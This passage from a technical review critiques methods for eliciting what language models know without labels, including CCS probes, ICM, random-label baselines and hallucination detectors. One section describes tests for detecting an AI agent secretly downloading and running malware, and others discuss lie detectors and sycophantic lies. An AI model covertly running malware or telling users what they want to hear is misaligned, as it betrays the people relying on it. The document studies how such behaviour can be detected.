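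This doesn't replace cluster normalization, which is meant for the harder problem of distractions that nobody has identified. The probe needs labels, and the researchers have to know which distraction to vary. Jang and colleagues even included negated questions from other tasks when they estimated which directions to remove.

### Easy labels and two ceilings

The words "Banana" and "Shed" are unlikely to divide a real dataset, so Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests with more realistic distractions in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They also included the main alternative to label-free methods, easy-to-hard generalization, which trains on easy labelled questions, as Mallen and colleagues did with Alice's. In these tests, the easy-to-hard probe learned from simple labelled number comparisons.

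The two ceilings were a supervised probe, trained on the task's own training set, and few-shot prompts with gold labels. Canavan and colleagues plot both ceilings without listing the values, so most of the exact comparisons below set a method's score against its own score on easier data, another method's score, or the best possible score.

Some choices made with labels favour the unsupervised probes. Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose whichever reading of each CCS or principal-component probe scored better, so these probes can't score below 0.5. The easy-to-hard probe gets its reading from the easy labels, so it can score below 0.5.

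The activations also came from the layer where CCS did best on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before any distractions were added. Finding that layer requires labels for the maths problems. The choice favours CCS over the easy-to-hard probe, and it may also lower the ceiling, since the labelled probe might have done better on another layer. Both effects make the label-free method look better than it would in practice.

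Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show how much the layer matters in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they misclassified almost every negated statement. They started to work on both kinds only in the middle layers. Someone who tested only on statements without "not" would have no reason to avoid the early layers.

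Labels can enter even earlier, in the construction of the dataset. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a 2026 analysis of truth directions in small language models, points out that a method can make no use of which statement in a pair is true and still depend on someone having known that exactly one of them is. This applies to the maths data from Canavan and colleagues, who kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem. If nobody had known the answers, both solutions in a pair might have been wrong.

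### Sycophancy, politics and toxicity

In the first set of tests, Canavan and colleagues gave the model a maths problem with a correct and an incorrect solution and asked it to choose the better one. They then added a distraction unrelated to correctness. In one version, they stated in the prompt that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. In the others, one solution had extra punctuation or was in the past or future tense.

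The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with extra punctuation and within 2 points with a different tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more prominent in the activations than punctuation or tense. This fits the results, but they don't measure prominence separately from its effect on accuracy, so the explanation is partly circular.

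Cluster normalization produced large gains on film reviews, but it didn't noticeably help either CCS or the principal-component method on the version with the professor, where the distraction is subtler. This may be because "the professor agrees with the first solution" divides the activations less cleanly than a fixed word at the end of the prompt.

Two other datasets contained natural distractions. One consists of political statements with unrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers agreed better with the leaning labels than with the accuracy labels, as they should. When the prompt asked about accuracy, every method's answers still agreed better with the leaning labels, except those of an ensemble method described below. On the other dataset, comments from news sites, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least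 about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked only about explicitness.

When another feature is more prominent than truth, a probe trained on labels has an extra advantage, because the labels show which of the two features the researchers want as well as the answer to each question. An unsupervised method might find both features and lack only the labels to choose between them. That choice would take far fewer labels than training a probe from scratch, so a large gap between the supervised and unsupervised results doesn't necessarily mean that the unsupervised method found nothing useful. To check, researchers could use the method to generate several candidate probes, then choose among them with a few labels.

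### When almost every training example is safe

Training data for detecting rare misbehaviour will be almost entirely harmless. Canavan and colleagues simulated this with sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run. In some sequences the agent was doing its assigned task, and in others it was secretly trying to download and run malware. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. No other method exceeded 0.75, even though labels were used to choose the better reading of each label-free probe. The easy-to-hard probe's score doesn't depend on the mix of safe and malicious commands, because it never trains on them. However, it was the best option only on the larger model. On Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with a balanced training set.

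The supervised probe is no longer an upper bound when every training example is safe. In that case, all the "safe" texts are true and all the "malicious" texts are false. Normalization gives both groups an average of zero along every direction. If the probe's raw score is z = θ · φ̃ + b, its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on a true text and log(1 + eᶻ) on a false one. Both functions are convex, so for a given b, the average loss is smallest when z is the same for every text. The best θ is therefore zero, and the probe learns nothing from the labels, which are correct but don't vary within either group.

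Canavan and colleagues seem to have anticipated this, since they score supervised probes trained on only one class by the better of their two readings, as they do random probes. An easy-to-hard probe could easily beat such a "ceiling". A supervised probe trained on a balanced set would be a better reference, because it would show what the activations contain regardless of how rare the malicious examples are.

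A shortcut in the data may also raise the ceiling. The safe and malicious sequences came from experiments in which a weaker model sometimes replaced the agent's commands. In the final data, 58% of the safe sequences include at least one command from the weaker model, while none of the malicious ones do. A probe that only recognised the weaker model's commands would rank a safe sequence above a malicious one with probability

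0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79.

This is higher than any label-free method scored on the unbalanced sets, and it requires no judgement about whether the commands are dangerous. A supervised probe could learn the shortcut from its labels, but an easy-to-hard probe trained on numbers could not. Nobody has tested how much the supervised probe relies on the shortcut, so part of that probe's lead may not come from detecting malware.

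The label-free methods did poorly on the commands even with a balanced training set, so lack of balance explains only some of the shortfall. Canavan and colleagues attribute the rest partly to other prominent features, such as the length of the answer.

On maths problems, CCS and the principal-component method did much worse when every training solution was correct, as the argument about normalization predicts. But to the surprise of Canavan and colleagues, they did about as well as on balanced data, or better, when every solution was incorrect. Perhaps incorrect solutions differ more in how wrong they look to the model, which would leave some variation along the truth direction after normalization.

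### Questions without a true answer

The last challenge mixes maths solutions with political claims, for example that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and the political claims in between.

The ceiling has to change for this task, because a supervised probe needs a label for every example and the political claims have no correct one. Leaving them out of training wouldn't be enough, since the probe could then give them any score at all. Canavan and colleagues instead give each political claim a target of 0.5. The loss on such a claim is

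−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0.5. In the few-shot ceiling, the political examples have the label "indeterminate".

The few-shot version is probably a less reliable reference. A model that has learned to answer "indeterminate" may assign low probability to both other answers and still strongly favour one over the other. If the score is the usual difference between their log-probabilities, the model would look confident about a claim it had correctly labelled indeterminate.

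Both ceilings also use information about which examples have an objective answer and what that answer is. A label-free method lacks both kinds of information, so the gap between it and the ceilings combines two disadvantages. A probe trained only on labelled maths solutions would help separate them, because it would show how confident a probe becomes about political claims when its training data includes correct answers in maths but no questions without an objective answer.

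Canavan and colleagues measure success with two numbers. One is the AUROC on the maths solutions. The other is the relative confidence,

R = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores on maths, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the average of each. R is 1 if every political claim gets a score equal to the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

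Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60%, where the ideal is 100%. If the two averages are equal, a value of 60% means that the political scores are spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores, so the method is nearly as confident about gun rights as about arithmetic.

Relative confidence can also be low when a method gives every political claim the same score. If that score is 1.15 standard deviations from the average for maths, relative confidence is again about 60%. CCS made a mistake of this kind by separating maths from politics instead of true from false. Bootstrapped few-shot prompting, which uses the model's own answers as examples, had a good AUROC on maths but came to classify all politically liberal claims as correct. Relative confidence alone can't distinguish these failures, so it helps that Canavan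 and colleagues also plot the distributions of scores. Among their examples, only the supervised probe does well on both AUROC and relative confidence.

The paper acknowledges that its mixture of maths solutions and political claims is artificial. The two look so different that a method can easily separate them by subject. A hard research question that the model can't answer might look just like one that it can. A method would then be less likely to separate the questions by subject, but recognising the ones the model can't answer would be much harder.

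### Combining several probes or adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. They added up the scores of 128 or 256 random directions or principal components. In one version, each new probe gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This makes the probes point the same way, but if most of them track a distraction, the ensemble will probably track it too.

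The second remedy is to add easy labelled data. One method trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard questions plus a supervised loss for the easy ones. Another trains an ensemble of probes on the hard questions and weights each probe by how well it does on the easy ones. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

Neither remedy worked reliably. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods to track factual accuracy more closely than political leaning when the model was prompted for accuracy, but they didn't solve the corresponding problem with toxic comments. One ensemble weighted using easy labels had a poor AUROC on the mixture of maths and politics. Rescaling the probes to stop any one from dominating an ensemble worsened performance when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

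Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, both plausible alternatives. They suggest that a rough classifier could rebalance a training set before CCS uses it, though the other distractions might skew that classifier too. They also didn't study models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they know.

### How far easy labels can be stretched

The good result with malicious commands is not the only evidence for easy-to-hard generalization. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements also worked on question answering, and that transfer was better in more capable models. They also trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, much as Levinstein and Herrmann had. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but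 succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is a low bar. Still, the trend is consistent with the malware test, where the easy-to-hard probe did much better on the larger model.

Transfer can fail even between closely related tasks. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, it had an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on those lists reached 0.82. The first probe thus recovered only 22% of the gap between chance and the second probe's score. Without the second probe, one might have concluded that the model couldn't count the cities. Poulis and colleagues think the model solves the two-city task by comparing two facts, which would explain why the first probe does poorly when the model has to count.

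Results from fine-tuning are mixed too. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training on only easy or only hard data transfers poorly to other difficulty levels, whereas work from 2024 found that easy data worked almost as well as hard data on hard tests. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems improved performance on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning. The training method and the definition of difficulty probably both matter, so there is no general rate at which easy labels can replace hard ones.

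Labels also have to separate truth from features that usually accompany it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes probes that transferred well between several kinds of factual and logical truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every one, so one direction worked for all of them, but the narrower training sets had not been enough to find it.

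Von Klinski and colleagues found a similar problem in several existing lie detectors, which seemed to track whether a model was following its instructions. Following instructions usually coincides with telling the truth when the instructions are honest, so the researchers trained a new probe on examples in which following the instructions meant saying something false. In tests on three models playing characters with false beliefs, it was the only probe whose AUROC never fell below 0.900. Training it required knowing about the confusion in advance and having labelled examples that separated instruction-following from truth.

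## Training on self-generated labels against training on correct labels

Researchers can have a model label the training examples itself and then train it on those labels, instead of probing its activations. Wen and colleagues did this with an algorithm called internal coherence maximization (ICM). On three tasks, training on ICM's labels came within about a point of training on gold labels. Later experiments suggest that the gap was small in large part because the datasets were easy and the supervised upper bound came from training on only a few thousand gold labels.

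### How ICM picks its labels

ICM uses a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. The data are unlabelled claims, for example that a certain solution to a maths problem is correct, and each claim needs the label "True" or "False". ICM looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. If D is the labelled set, xᵢ a claim and yᵢ its label, the mutual predictability is

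P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i),

where p is the probability that the model gives the label when its prompt contains the other labelled examples. Labels that follow a concept the model understands score well, because the other examples reveal the concept. Random labels score badly.

Calling every claim "True" would also make the labels easy to predict. To prevent this, ICM counts the contradictions I(D), which are pairs of labels that can't both be right. Two different answers to one maths problem can't both be true, and neither can "reply A is better than B" and "reply B is better than A". The full score is

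U(D) = αP(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of predictability. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

1. It gives eight randomly chosen examples random labels.
2. It picks another example and adds the label that the model finds most probable given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the best.
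4. It accepts the change if U goes up. If U goes down by d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where T shrinks over time, so the search becomes pickier.

The search can return to an example and change its label. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

A new label adds a negative term to P(D), so unless it removes a contradiction, it raises the score only by making the existing labels easier to predict. ICM therefore often has to accept a lower score to make progress. Since α multiplies every drop in predictability, a large α can stall the search. Wen and colleagues sometimes reduced α from 50 to 20 or 30 for this reason, and they chose when to do so by the speed of the search, without looking at gold labels.

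Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the CCS objective. It is only a partial answer, because an arbitrary list of labels scores badly on mutual predictability, but a property that the model easily learns from examples, such as whether a text ends in "Banana", could score as well as truth does.

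### Scores next to gold labels

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths solutions and the 70B version for the other tasks. TruthfulQA contains true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The gender task uses pairs of blog posts, on which human annotators did little better than chance. The table gives test accuracies, with approximate zero-shot scores as the floor. One column gives results for Llama models trained on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial chat model.

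| Task | Zero-shot | GPT-4o's labels | ICM | Gold labels | Gap recovered by ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | 48% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% | 97% |
| Author gender | 65% | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% | 95% |

The test sets contain 2,971 maths solutions and 1,000 TruthfulQA answers, which gives each score a standard error of just under one point, so it is fair to call ICM and gold labels roughly equal on these two tasks. CCS reached only 67% on maths and 63% on TruthfulQA, even though Wen and colleagues used the test labels to pick its best layer and the better of its two readings.

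To test whether some wrong labels simply have little effect, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped gold labels until they were as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with the flipped labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's labels. ICM's errors seem to do less damage because they fit the model's existing concept of the task. This helps on a benchmark where that concept is mostly right, but it would also reinforce the model's misconceptions.

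### Why human labels are not an upper bound

On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, the task is to say which reply is more helpful and harmless. ICM scored 68.0%, while training on human labels scored 65.5%. Each training label is one person's choice, but each test label is the majority vote of four people, so the supervised model was trained on noisier labels than those used to test it. Its score is therefore not a proper upper bound, which would require training on majority votes too. Wen and colleagues report no such score.

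The majority votes are imperfect as well. If each person picks the better reply 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of four, with ties broken at random, is right 78% of the time. A perfect judge of replies would then score only 78% against these votes. Nobody knows the real error rate, so we can't tell how far ICM's 68% is from the highest achievable score. ICM's lead over the human labels is also uncertain, since both scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points on 933 test examples.

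The same caution applies to Wen and colleagues' largest experiment, in which they trained a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. A variant of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. To avoid fitting every example into one prompt, it split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one, relabelled the remaining part and repeated these steps. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on high-quality human labels, then used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

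A third reward model judged this comparison, so the result shows that this model scored both assistants about equally. Wen and colleagues also tested their reward models directly on RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled reply pairs, where the human labels made more difference. With 5,000 examples each, ICM was slightly ahead of human labels on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku but behind on Claude 4 Sonnet. On the two hardest parts of the benchmark, most reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%, a gain that ICM didn't match on Sonnet.

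### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which exactly one contained the word "sun", and labelled that poem the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not favour the word "sun".

A supervised model could learn this rule from a modest number of labels, since detecting a word is easy. The skyline would then be high and the gap recovered close to zero, but this would not show that ICM had failed to elicit latent knowledge. The model can recognise the word "sun", but it lacks the information that people want this property, and only the labels or a better description of the task can supply that.

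The sun task is artificial, but when gold labels follow a convention, as in parsing, there is also a part of the gap to the supervised upper bound that no label-free method can close.

### How far random labels get

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM account for its performance. They used the same datasets and similar settings but replaced the search with methods that need much less compute.

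The simplest method, a few-shot prompt with random labels, recovered 53–93% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and prompts with many gold labels. Fine-tuning on labels produced by such prompts recovered 62–96% of the gap to fine-tuning on gold labels. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the gain must come from the examples, which show the model what the questions look like and how to reply.

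On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of prompts with gold labels, so this comparison hardly measures the value of correct labels. On the maths solutions, random labels raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, where it levelled off. Gold labels raised it to 68%, about 17 points above zero-shot prompting, but only 7 of those points depend on the labels being correct. The random-label prompt is therefore a better baseline than zero-shot prompting for judging whether a method has found any correct answers.

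Bootstrapping closes most of the remaining gap. The model answers some questions zero-shot, and its answers become the labels in an eight-example prompt. Its answers to that prompt then become the labels in a 128-example prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues combined this with a consistency step between rounds. Given two competing replies, for example, the step marks the claim the model is more confident in as true and the opposite claim as false. The combination recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning.

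ICM's explicit search for mutually predictable labels doesn't seem necessary on these datasets. Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability anyway, because each new label depends on earlier ones. On Alpaca and the maths solutions, even fine-tuning on zero-shot answers after a consistency step almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of this gap "is not a very high bar". Bootstrapping was far less reliable on the harder test sets of Canavan and colleagues.

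### More gold labels raise the skyline

Both studies used 2,000 to 2,600 gold labels for their supervised upper bounds, but the maths and Alpaca datasets have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples, accuracy with gold labels rose by around 10 points. The label-free methods gained less, and in most cases nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance, instead of having the model produce new ones during training, prevented the collapse, but random labels and bootstrapping still gained nothing from the larger dataset.

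Nobody has tested ICM itself at this size, partly because of the computation it requires. Each step recomputes the probability of every label already in the set, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Fifteen times as many examples would take about 225 times as much computation. Labelling just 256 examples with the 70B model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end processors.

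If ICM stayed at 77.0% on the maths solutions while the skyline rose by 10 points, the share of the gap it recovers would fall from 96% to 72% without any change in the method. The published figure means that training on ICM's labels gives about the same accuracy as training on 2,560 gold labels. Fewer gold labels may be enough to match ICM, if accuracy had already levelled off before 2,560.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large fine-tuning runs teach the model something new, while small ones mostly elicit what it already knows. That is plausible, since a model can learn what a task is from a few examples but can't learn much maths from them. The 10 points don't prove it, though, because some knowledge may take thousands of examples to elicit. The model could also be learning quirks of the dataset, such as which mistakes the solutions tend to contain or which gold label doubtful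 cases tend to get.

The appropriate skyline depends on what one wants to know. Training on the smaller set gives a better estimate of how well a method elicits existing knowledge, although even 2,000 labels can teach the model something. Training on the larger set shows how much accuracy people lose by not having labels. A paper that reports only the skyline from the smaller set may give the impression that the model can't do much better.

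### How the floor moved on the gender task

On the gender task, the two results differ mainly in zero-shot accuracy. Wen and colleagues reported a zero-shot accuracy of about 65% and a supervised upper bound of about 80%. Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% zero-shot and 78% with gold labels, which narrowed the gap from 15 points to 3. One extra point of accuracy therefore recovers 33% of the gap in the later result, compared with 7% in the earlier one.

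A better prompt is probably part of the cause, though Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure. The original prompts ended in a space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so in their training data, a space on its own mostly comes before a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and random-label prompting more. Since the published ICM scores come from the old prompts, ICM might also do somewhat better with the new ones.

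Wen and colleagues presented this task as a case where ICM elicits an ability that human labels can't, because the annotators were only 60% accurate. The model does have that ability, but if simply asking it gives the higher baseline of 75%, it already far outperforms the annotators without ICM or any other training method.

### Gold labels inside the consistency rule

Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true". According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in the experiments used the gold labels, requiring two answers to the same question to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and opposite labels if they didn't.

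This leaks information about the labels. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all labelled false. Under the rule, the four claims must be either all true or all false, so a model that recognises Rome as a capital can get the other three right. The ordinary rule would have allowed one of them to be true.

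If a model independently judged each of five linked answers correctly 70% of the time, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. The actual rule uses the most confident judgement instead of a vote, but it gives a similar kind of advantage, which would not exist on a task without gold labels.

In the scores reported above, the leak could have improved only the training labels. Shrivastava and colleagues applied consistency rules to test answers in a side experiment but left those results out of their main comparison. Wen and colleagues found that ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA without any consistency rule, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the leak. But 97% probably overestimates how much of the gap a label-free method would recover. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their scores comparable, so their TruthfulQA results have this problem too.

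### Attempts to reproduce ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble getting ICM to work. They ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have given good results, but finding the peak requires gold labels.

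However, one member of Wen and colleagues' team replicated the findings with separate code on Claude 3.5 Haiku's base model. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) then used ICM to predict the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party. Feng also worked on the original paper, so this second study isn't fully independent. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept the labels with the highest score. This selection needs no gold labels and may protect against a bad run.

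Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.7% on a survey of national opinions when prompted with ICM's labels and 71.2% when prompted with gold labels. The scores were 81.9% and 81.0% on a survey of American political opinions, and 78.7% and 79.2% on preferences between chatbot replies. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent scored about 8 points lower on both surveys, and no better than zero-shot prompting on the national one. This supports the earlier finding that ICM's errors do less harm than random ones.

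Smaller models did less well. On the national survey, the other five models that Mahbub and colleagues tested recovered roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement from gold labels. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM than with zero-shot prompting on three of four datasets. ICM evidently can work, but without gold labels it would be hard to tell a good run from a collapsed one.

### Coherence as compression

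Why should consistent answers be more accurate? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical account. Put the questions in some order and let the model answer them one at a time, with its earlier answers in view. The coherence of a set of answers is

χ = Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, answers 1 to n − 1).

If the model's predictions obey the rules of probability, the order makes no difference and χ is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. By a standard result in coding theory, −χ is the number of bits needed to encode the answers using a code based on the model. Coherent answers are therefore those the model can compress well. Qiu and colleagues prove that debate between two copies of a model, each revising its argument in response to the other, searches for coherent answers, and that a simple form of bootstrapping does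 so approximately.

ICM is closely related to coherence, but it predicts each label from all the others, not only the earlier ones. It can therefore favor labels that predict each other well but are improbable as a set. Suppose the model gives a joint probability of 1% to all the labels being "True", but is almost certain of any one label given that the others are "True". The mutual predictability of this set is close to zero, its maximum. Suppose also that the correct labels have a joint probability of 30%, and that the model is almost certain of each one given the rest, except for one to which it gives 50%. Their mutual predictability is about −1 bit, so ICM's first term is higher for "True" everywhere. Coherence is higher for the correct labels, at −1.7 bits against −6.6. This may be why ICM needed its consistency rule on Alpaca, where the search without the rule almost always ended with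 the same label on every example.

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy of methods that learn from N gold labels and many unlabelled questions. These methods choose answers that fit the gold labels and are also short to describe. The bound is highest when the code used to measure description length comes from the best available approximation to the process that produces correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation anyone has. On this view, the supervision in "unsupervised" methods comes from the text the model was trained on.

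The theorem gives only a lower bound on accuracy, and a higher lower bound doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. The bound subtracts √(2 log₂(1/δ)/N) from the accuracy, where δ is the probability that the bound fails, and the proof needs log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits in the description. If the description is 100 bits long, log₂(1/δ) is 1,000 and there are 2,000 gold labels, the subtracted term equals 1, so the bound rules out nothing. The claim that coherence is enough without any explicit gold labels remains a conjecture, and Qiu and colleagues haven't compared their approach with other ways of favouring simple answers.

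Still, the account makes sense of the poem task. Nothing in the model's predictions singles out the preference for "sun", so the correct labels take about as many bits as random ones, and a search for short descriptions wouldn't favor them. The account also suggests that coherence should mislead when a false set of answers compresses better than the true one, as could happen with a widespread misconception. A systematic error can be plausible across many related contexts, so such plausibility doesn't amount to truthfulness, contrary to what Qiu and colleagues write.

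In one experiment, coherence optimization raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on 100 school maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9% during the search, but picking the best round requires gold labels. Meta, which made the model, reports 44.4% on the full benchmark. The evaluations aren't directly comparable, but the starting score was far enough below Meta's that much of the gain may be recovered performance that the model could already reach with a good prompt.

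### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has produced a similarly surprising result. In the standard method for maths, a model writes solutions and receives a reward when its final answer matches the answer key. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned rewards by coin toss instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a popular benchmark, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with correct ones, so random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards were clearly better even for Qwen.

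Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the effect mainly to contamination, meaning the benchmark was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The floor was also too low, as on the gender task, because Qwen did much worse with the official chat template than without it. Much of the apparent gain only brought it back to its score without the template. Shao and colleagues instead propose that a limit on the size of each training update favours behaviours the model already has, such as writing out Python code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews these explanations and a third, based on the model's general strength, and describes the question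 as open.

Contamination could in principle inflate the ICM results too. Wen and colleagues point out that Llama, unlike Qwen, doesn't improve with random rewards, and that they reformatted the maths problems and TruthfulQA. They also cite the near-chance zero-shot scores, but these are weaker evidence against contamination. A few examples with random labels raised those scores by 10 points or more, so a low zero-shot score is a poor measure of what the model has stored.

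## Hallucination detection with and without labels

Hallucination detection means predicting whether a model's answer to a question is wrong, so that a user can ignore or check it. Researchers get gold labels by comparing the model's answers with reference answers, usually with an automatic similarity measure or another model as judge. Supervised detectors train on these labels, but they don't always score higher than unsupervised ones.

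### Three kinds of detector

A model that knows the answer to a question should give the same answer every time, while one that is making something up will probably vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this variation without labels. (Farquhar also led the "Banana" and "Shed" experiments.) Their method has three steps:

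1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Another language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group c add up to P(c), and the semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group as P(c). If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03.

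Semantic entropy can detect wrong answers only if they are also arbitrary. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times and get an entropy of 0. The method can also flag correct answers if it groups them incorrectly. One model, asked when a television service was launched, sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method flagged its correct answer because it grouped the two forms separately.

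Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use the model's activations instead. They collect many answers that nobody has checked, take the activations at the end of each one and subtract the average. They then find the k directions along which the results vary most and give each answer the score

ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²,

where f is the answer's centred activation, vⱼ is one of the directions, and σⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. HaloScope provisionally labels answers above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as true, then trains a small neural network on these labels.

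Provisionally labelling the answers farthest from the average as false works best if most answers are true. In the simplest case, true and false answers cluster around two points a distance D apart. If a share π of the answers are false, the overall average lies (1 − π)D from the false cluster and πD from the true one. The false answers are therefore farther from the average only when π is below one half, and above that the provisional labels are reversed. Models sometimes get most questions wrong. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B answered only 23.5% of the questions in one dataset correctly.

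The supervised alternative is a correctness probe, trained on answers labelled right or wrong. A common version is SAPLMA, by Azaria and Mitchell. Levinstein and Herrmann used Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements in their negation tests.

### Detectors that come close to full supervision

On TruthfulQA, with LLaMA-2-7B as the model, HaloScope scored an AUROC of 0.786. Du and colleagues' supervised oracle, a classifier trained on gold labels for the same answers, scored 0.810. HaloScope achieved 92% of the oracle's improvement over chance without the roughly 510 labels used to train the oracle. The test set has only about 200 questions, which gives each score a standard error of around 0.03, so it is uncertain which detector is better.

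HaloScope also isn't entirely label-free, because Du and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. By the standard that Shi and colleagues proposed for parsing, HaloScope should at least beat a probe trained on those 100 labels.

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (Park, Du and colleagues, 2025) also trains on a few gold labels, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets, plus 100 for validation. It trains a "truthfulness separator vector", a list of numbers added to the activations at one layer while the model processes a finished answer. Training adjusts the vector until right and wrong answers form two separate clusters in the last layer. The method then gives the unlabelled answers provisional labels based on how close they are to each cluster, keeping the proportions of right and wrong the same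 as in the labelled set. It adds the 128 most confidently labelled examples to the training set and continues training.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. "Few labels" means 32 or 64.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.627 |
| SAPLMA, all labels | 0.782 | 0.837 | 0.773 | 0.628 |
| Separator vector, few labels only | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
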